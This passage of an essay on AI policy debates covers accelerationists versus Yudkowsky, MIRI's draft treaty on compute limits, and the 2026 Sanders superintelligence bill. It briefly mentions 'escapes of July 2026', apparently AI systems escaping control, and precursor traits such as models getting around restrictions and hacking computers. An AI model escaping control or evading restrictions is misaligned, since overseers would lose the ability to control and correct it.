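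So Yudkowsky's summary of the quarrel was too simple. He and Verdon disagree about what would replace humans, as well as about how much human survival matters. Verdon expects competition to favour conscious minds. If it favoured unconscious ones, the result would be a disaster by his values as well as by Yudkowsky's. Neither side has much evidence on this. Humans evolved to be conscious, which suggests that consciousness was useful to animals, but engineers may find other ways to get the same abilities.

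Verdon did debate Connor Leahy, an AI safety advocate with views about as strict as Yudkowsky's. In *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, Mowshowitz writes that he, Leahy and Verdon turned out to have similar views of how the world works, but that their remaining differences mattered a great deal. Verdon briefly conceded that energy and growth were not the only things he valued for their own sake. Mowshowitz also complains that Verdon kept switching between modest claims and sweeping ones. Afterwards, Verdon invited Yudkowsky to a discussion too, then went back to attacking his opponents on Twitter.

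### "Decel" and the exchange with Khosla

The movement's favourite insult is "decel", short for "decelerationist". Studio Dirt's guide to the slang defines decels as people who oppose economic growth, and lists "safetycels" separately for those who put safety first. In practice, accelerationists applied "decel" to anyone who wanted to slow AI. The word therefore implies that anyone who fears superintelligence also dislikes power stations and economic growth.

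Mowshowitz objected that most of the people called decels were more enthusiastic about technology than 95% of the public. He also thought the insult would backfire, because the people using it assume that nobody would choose to be a decel, and many people outside Silicon Valley might. That October, in a passage Fortune quotes, the columnist Ezra Klein had similarly warned that contempt for society would turn people against the politics of growth.

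In early December 2023 Vinod Khosla, an investor who co-founded Sun Microsystems and was an early backer of OpenAI, joined the argument. Mowshowitz replied that Khosla had failed to understand his opponents. He said that he, Yudkowsky and almost everyone else worried about extinction from AI were "radically 99th percentile pro-nuclear-power" and, like Khosla, favoured most other new technologies.

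Khosla did not soften his position. Robison (2023), in *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla*, reports that at a conference on 12 December he put the danger from a sentient AI at about the level of an asteroid strike. He called China a far greater worry and thought the danger from AI hardly worth discussing. He accused the OpenAI directors who had just tried to remove their chief executive, Sam Altman, of "applying the wrong religion". Beltran (2023), in *Vinod Khosla sees risk ahead*, reports that he also compared AI with nuclear technology and biotechnology, arguing that every powerful technology carries some risk.

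Yudkowsky can agree with that last remark. He claims that people survive accidents with the other two and learn from them. The asteroid comparison is more relevant because it concerns how likely extinction is. If Khosla were right about that, there would be very little reason for a ban.

Mowshowitz is an ally, so his word alone does not establish what Yudkowsky thinks about nuclear power. Yudkowsky has said little about it himself. The best evidence is his 2008 essay, in which he recalls siding with Pournelle against the opponents of nuclear power and still thinks he had roughly the right opponents. There is less evidence of his views on housing, where Mowshowitz also wants far fewer restrictions, and Yudkowsky may not share every position his allies hold.

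### One dial for all technology

Verdon and bayeslord appeared on the podcast Moment of Zen, where one topic was "Will we botch AI like we botched nuclear?" The worry behind that question leads to a serious objection to Yudkowsky's exception, and Mowshowitz stated that objection most fully. In 2023 he tried to understand why Andreessen and Tyler Cowen, both of whom he admired, were making what he considered very bad arguments about AI. He guessed that they thought of politics as having a single dial of progress.

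The dial stands for how readily a society lets people do things without permission. Many small decisions move it, and it affects housing, energy, medicine and AI together. Turning it up leads to more building and discoveries but also more accidents and lost jobs, while a lower setting protects people from some harms but leaves them poorer.

Someone who believes this can agree that a careful, narrow exception for extinction risks would be best, since no one would benefit from progress after extinction. But they would argue that public debate cannot handle anything so precise. Voters and officials hear a warning about superintelligence as a reason to distrust technology, and they become less supportive of technology in general. The new rules for AI would also protect established companies and obstruct harmless uses while doing little about the real danger. And a stagnant, quarrelsome society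 would make worse decisions about AI. On this view, it would be wiser to praise progress in public and work on extinction risks quietly with the few people who can do something about them.

The objection is awkward for Yudkowsky because it could hold even if he is right about AI. It also resembles his own reluctance, when he was young, to accept any slowdown.

Mowshowitz accepted much of the accelerationists' argument. If the only choice were to speed up or slow down all technology together, he would speed it up as much as was ever likely to be possible, even though faster AI might kill everyone. He thought a richer and more hopeful society would have more to protect and would find it easier to be careful.

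Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, adds that most technologies end up overregulated. This would be a problem even if rules for AI affected nothing else. Yudkowsky can't easily dispute the pattern, because he has spent years complaining about the FDA. Anyone who believes his account of drug approval should expect an AI regulator to be slow and overcautious too, and to stay that way long after the reasons for its rules have gone.

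Barnett also considers how the delay would affect people alive now. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, he argues for faster AI because it would bring better medicine and greater prosperity to billions of them, and notes that people seldom demand a calculation about the next billion years in other areas of life. But extinction would kill the same billions, so the two can be compared without considering the far future. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. On the very generous assumption that AI would prevent all those deaths from the day a ban began, a thirty-year ban, Yudkowsky's rough minimum for solving alignment, would result in 1.8 billion deaths. Counting lives alone, the ban would be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 22.5 percentage points. If AI prevented only some of those deaths, the threshold would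 be much lower. Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger is far above the threshold, while Khosla's would not justify even a short delay.

### Replies to the objection

The single dial poorly describes how regulation has worked. For example, the fees that sped up drug review from 1992 did not depend on a general change in attitudes toward technology. Mowshowitz gives the example of Covid-19. Public argument mostly narrowed to a choice between doing more and returning to normal, but advice about masks, surfaces and meeting outdoors became somewhat more sensible. He credits people who supported good precautions and opposed silly ones.

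The theory can also be self-fulfilling. If influential people insist that everyone must be either an accelerationist or a decel, they exclude people who want more reactors but no superintelligence, who would then have little reason to help with housing or energy. Mowshowitz proposed a bargain in which people worried about AI would campaign harder for progress in other areas, and the accelerationists would stop attacking efforts to prevent extinction.

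These replies are more convincing as a defense of modest safety rules than of Yudkowsky's proposal. His cap on computing power would fall over time, so the exception would cover more ordinary computing every few years. Even if nobody used it as a precedent for regulating reactors or drugs, it would be a large and growing restriction. He can answer that the alternative is worse, but this depends on his estimate of the danger and doesn't show that the exception would stay narrow.

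### Buterin's middle position

In late 2023 Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed d/acc to offer builders a better option than full speed or a halt. The "d" has several meanings. The a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* defines it as "defensive / decentralized acceleration". The programme for Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024), on which Buterin appeared with Hanson, adds democracy and differential progress, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The programme's examples include defences against disease, secure computing, better ways for the public to work out what is true, and longevity research.

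Buterin's proposal avoids much of the single-dial objection because he is asking for more technology. Mowshowitz thought it was a promising approach. It also fits Sam Marks's hope that developers can use the time before superintelligence to strengthen the world's defences.

Yudkowsky has a long-standing reason to doubt that Buterin's proposal would be enough. He argued in the late 1990s that attack had been beating defence since 1945, and a superintelligence would be a far more capable attacker than any that people have faced. Buterin also wants AI decentralised so that no government or company gains too much power, but a worldwide limit on computing is much easier to enforce if a few supervised data centres hold most of the chips. Still, secure computers and protection from engineered diseases would be useful whether or not anybody bans superintelligence, and Yudkowsky's position gives him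 no reason to oppose them.

### The quarrel in 2026

Verdon and Buterin debated in early 2026, and Andreessen's firm, a16z, posted the recording on 9 April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). They discussed whether anyone can steer AI progress and whether open-source AI would keep power from concentrating. By then many people thought Verdon's movement was finished. *The slow death of the accelerationist*, an essay from about the same time, calls e/acc "for the most part, dead". It argues that believing in AI stopped setting people apart once everyone could see that AI mattered. It also blames a flood of mediocre AI products and growing anxiety about jobs.

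A commenter suggested that e/acc had faded because it had largely got what it wanted, a technology industry free to build without regulation. Both explanations may be partly right, and neither implies that accelerationists have changed their minds. On 1 January 2026 Andreessen's firm reissued a 2023 podcast episode, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize still argue for speed, but they base their argument on economics rather than on thermodynamics, as Verdon did.

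After the escapes of July 2026, the accelerationists' opponents gained unlikely allies in the AI workers who asked for a slower pace. In 2023, accelerationists would have called all of these workers decels.

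## Whether a libertarian can support a worldwide ban

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) is Yudkowsky's fullest account of how someone with libertarian sympathies can ask for a worldwide ban. He published it on 13 April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house earlier that month. Some opponents of AI regulation had argued that anyone who truly expects AI to kill everyone must approve of such attacks. Yudkowsky disagreed, and the essay explains why he wants governments, and nobody else, to stop AI by force.

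### Law and force

As a child, Yudkowsky read a remark by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. O'Rourke reasoned that the state fines people who don't pay, jails them if they refuse to pay the fine, and shoots them if they try to escape. Yudkowsky drew the libertarian lesson that government depends on violence, even when it is rightful. He still counts himself among the "old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians", after the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, and he considers it beneath his dignity to pretend that his proposed ban does not involve force.

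But he now sees an important difference between a well-run state and a bandit. People can predict the state's force and avoid it, because it comes from a few sources, such as a country or a city, whose rules ordinary people can learn. Someone who pays their taxes does not get shot. The rules may still be unjust. He gives the examples of a peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest and rents that soar because the law forbids new housing. Even so, people are safer under a bad law they can obey than among attackers they cannot foresee. He wants Altman to have nothing to fear except the law, which would forbid everyone, including Altman, from building a superintelligence.

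Yudkowsky had begun working this out in 2023, when critics accused him of calling for violence in a TIME article. He replied that George Orwell and Heinlein had taught him to be honest about force. Orwell observed that totalitarians hide mass graves behind vague phrases, and Heinlein thought that citizens who carry no gun should not feel morally superior to the police who protect them. Yudkowsky thought they would have disagreed about threats that nobody has to carry out. Orwell would count the people actually killed or impoverished, while Heinlein would see little moral difference between threatening force and using it. Yudkowsky leaned towards Heinlein. He also insisted that lawful force differs from unlawful force. For example, he thinks housing restrictions are wrong, but he did not endorse shooting the city councillor who enforces them.

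The 2026 essay gives a fuller reason for that distinction, one that brings his view closer to Orwell's. If what matters is whether people can foresee and avoid force, a threat that everyone heeds is much better than one that somebody has to carry out.

He adds that private violence would fail even if the people committing it had no morals. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut the company down, Google would replace him. If one AI company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips it had meant to use. Only a rule that applies everywhere could prevent superintelligence, and he thinks only states could enforce one.

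One reader agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilante justice but doubted that states reliably provide it. In the English Civil War, Parliament defended established norms against a king who was breaking them, and modern prosecutors have wide freedom to choose whom they charge. Yudkowsky limited his claim to states that work well, so these examples don't refute it. But his case for a ban requires the officials who enforce it to follow rules that other people can learn.

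### Who should decide about a danger

The essay also sets out Yudkowsky's general view of when the law should interfere with a product:

- If the product endangers only customers who know what they are getting into, then "by strong default" it is a matter between them and the company.
- If it might kill people near the customer, it is a regional matter. Different cities and countries can try different laws, and people can choose where to live.
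- If it kills people on the other side of the planet, it is a matter for international negotiation and treaties.

Whether to take a risky new drug is mostly the patient's decision, which fits Yudkowsky's long-standing complaints about the FDA. But the patient has to know the risks, so there is still a case for laws requiring honest labels. Thalidomide is harder to classify because it injured children who had not chosen to take it. Yudkowsky himself gives cigarette smoke as an example of a regional matter. Carbon emissions warm countries that did not produce them, so they are a matter for a treaty, as is superintelligence.

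This settles who should decide about a danger, but not what they should decide. Almost nobody wants a treaty that bans all carbon emissions at once. Each tonne does a little more damage, so governments can weigh that damage against the cost of avoiding it and negotiate a limit. To justify a total ban, Yudkowsky needs a further premise, which he gives elsewhere in the essay. He argues that preventing one coal-fired power station makes the world slightly cooler a century later, but that shutting down 5% of AI research would only make everyone die slightly later, rather than save 5% of the people.

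Yudkowsky thinks the harm from superintelligence is all or nothing, and that a single one built anywhere would be enough to cause it. His case for the ban still depends on his argument that developers would probably fail and would get no second try. A libertarian who thinks the danger is much lower can agree with everything he says about who should decide and still reject the ban.

A stricter libertarian might object that a company training an AI has not yet harmed anyone. Courts can often wait until someone is injured and then make the culprit pay damages, which leaves people freer than requiring permission in advance. But after human extinction, nobody would be left to pay damages or collect them. If the risk is real and large, this is a good reason to act before the harm occurs.

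Yudkowsky had already made the argument about borders to politicians who asked his opinion of a national ban on new data centres. He told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from another country. They later added limits on exporting chips to countries without similar rules. The proposal was probably the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 25 March. Yudkowsky wrote that politicians had in some cases turned out to be more sensible than "angry libertarian literature" had led him to expect.

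### MIRI's draft treaty

In the essay, Yudkowsky summarises the ban as putting the expensive chips that companies use to train and run large AIs into a limited number of data centres, where they would operate only under international supervision. Four members of MIRI's technical governance team had worked out the details in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes a treaty led by the United States and China, which other countries would then join. The two governments would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, with a technical body beneath it to track chips and inspect data centres.

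The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times what the draft would allow. People could keep using existing models.

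Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s could reach the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the prohibited level. Private owners could keep their chips, though those with smaller clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

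Before a run that needs approval, the developer would have to disclose all its code and training data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be in the building and approve the run in writing. They would check that the developer used only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the AI looked dangerous. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a government could request a short-notice inspection of a declared facility in another country, with the Council's approval. Governments would have five days to answer questions about a suspected violation and would have to give a year's notice before leaving the treaty. If anyone tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military force.

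The restrictions on research are harder for a libertarian to accept. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. An H100 is about three to ten times as powerful as a typical home computer, so at that rate the limit of 16 H100s would have to shrink to one home computer in roughly four years. Scher and his co-authors doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their draft would instead control or prohibit research on more efficient AI chips, on training spread across many sites, and on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

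A cap on computing power gets broader every year, and MIRI's answer is to restrict research. This would protect millions of computer owners by limiting what thousands or tens of thousands of specialists may study. MIRI concedes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". One precedent it cites is the American "born secret" doctrine of 1946, under which certain nuclear information is secret from the moment it exists.

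The draft only partly meets Yudkowsky's standard for lawful force. A developer can count operations before a run starts, so the numerical limits are easy to learn and obey. But the head of the technical body could tighten them immediately, for up to thirty days, and could also expand what counts as restricted research. An inspector could block a run that broke no published rule. A cautious developer could avoid most of this by staying below 10²² FLOP, but anyone doing more ambitious work would depend on the judgement of officials from two rival governments.

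### Whether a ban would need a tyranny

Some critics say that only a worldwide tyranny could stop everyone from building superintelligence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky replies that people in the 1940s and 1950s also expected every country to acquire nuclear weapons unless a world dictatorship prevented it. Instead, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to slow the spread of the weapons, despite hating each other. Ordinary people never had to take daily orders from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Almost nobody would notice a law against spending billions of dollars on smuggled chips and a secret data centre.

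The comparison is close for hardware. A bomb needs nuclear material that is hard to make, and advanced AI needs chips that few companies can supply. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC uses. The largest data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips, but that clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to locate.

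Non-proliferation was only a partial success, however. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons. The world survived those failures, but Yudkowsky thinks it would not survive one superintelligence. The established nuclear powers also gave up less, because the nuclear treaty let them keep their weapons, whereas an AI ban would require the United States and China to stop their own most advanced AI projects. Governments had seen what an atomic bomb does to a city, but they still disagree about whether superintelligence is dangerous. AI also gets three times easier to build every year, unlike a bomb.

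Non-proliferation is good evidence that inspectors can control a dangerous technology without ruling everybody's lives, but much weaker evidence that they can prevent every failure for decades. Over time, governments might have to choose between a more intrusive ban and a less reliable one.

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence, possibly as few as one to ten people, might gain unrivalled power. A libertarian should take this seriously, since private companies can do harm too. But the draft treaty would also give two governments, one of them a one-party state, a veto over AI research in every member country. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers and public reporting as safeguards, which would help most in countries where courts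 and newspapers can already restrain the government.

### The Sanders bill and its critics

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed an American ban. Their bill would pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Developers would then need federal approval to release advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The penalties resemble those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a ban abroad, which Yudkowsky considers essential.

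The permanent ban covers more than its name suggests. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Matching humans is closer to the usual meaning of AGI, and lawyers could argue for years about whether a particular system had matched them.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a technology think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medicine and lower costs for families. Yudkowsky would agree that much AI is beneficial, so this objection has force only if the danger is small.

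Del Schlangen objected more specifically, in Reason in November, that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies already have. The bill would also forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy an AI with any of six "precursor" traits, meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The bill's sponsors had announced that current models can do both. Schlangen added that the bill would punish people who broke it recklessly as well as those who broke it intentionally.

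If the wording is as he describes, he is right. The sponsors may not intend to destroy every such system, since according to their press release the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But a ban on possession goes well beyond a pause on new development. It also makes the law unpredictable, because developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it, so they could commit a crime without knowing beforehand that the model would be illegal. MIRI's team would also prefer to regulate what an AI can do, but chose to count computing operations because nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities.

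The overlap between the two proposals is still awkward for MIRI. Its draft aims to stop AI development before systems can automate AI research. Schlangen reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. The draft warned in 2025 that once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how companies train it. If current models are already close to that point, a ban that lets everyone keep running them may be too weak, but restricting who can run them would be much harder to reconcile with libertarian politics.

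MIRI does not appear to have taken a public position for or against the Sanders bill. Cappelletti mentions supporters at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including an engineer who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of current AI development. Soares advised on a different bill, Representative Brad Sherman's. Sherman's office credits him in its announcement, *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, and complains there that almost nobody is working on truly catastrophic risks from AI. Advising on that bill does not amount to support for a new federal department or for prison terms.

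### The politics of MIRI's staff

Yudkowsky speaks for himself when he calls himself a liberaltarian. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states the institute's position that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably cause human extinction, and that governments could prevent this with a sufficiently aggressive policy. A socialist could agree with both claims, as could someone who wanted stricter rules for drugs and nuclear power.

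MIRI's other leading figures have written far less than Yudkowsky about technology in general. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive, gave evidence to a Senate forum on AI in November 2023. His *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023) gives the institute's official perspective on smarter-than-human AI, so it is poor evidence of his personal views on subjects such as the FDA.

There is a little more evidence about whether Soares is a libertarian, since he shares Yudkowsky's support for human enhancement, but a person can want lighter rules for gene editing without being a libertarian. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for their book, says "We are not policy experts" and describes the treaty as a preliminary draft of one possible proposal.

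Rob Bensinger, who also works at MIRI, is listed with Soares and Bourgon in the draft's acknowledgements, which include a note that the people thanked do not necessarily endorse the draft. None of the three seems to have published a description of their own politics like Yudkowsky's.

The draft comes closest to a general view of technology from anyone at MIRI besides Yudkowsky. It says that bans "are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies" and that superintelligence is uniquely dangerous. It would exempt self-driving cars and medical AI. This is the AGI exception without the libertarian philosophy, and it takes up one sentence in a document of more than fifty pages.
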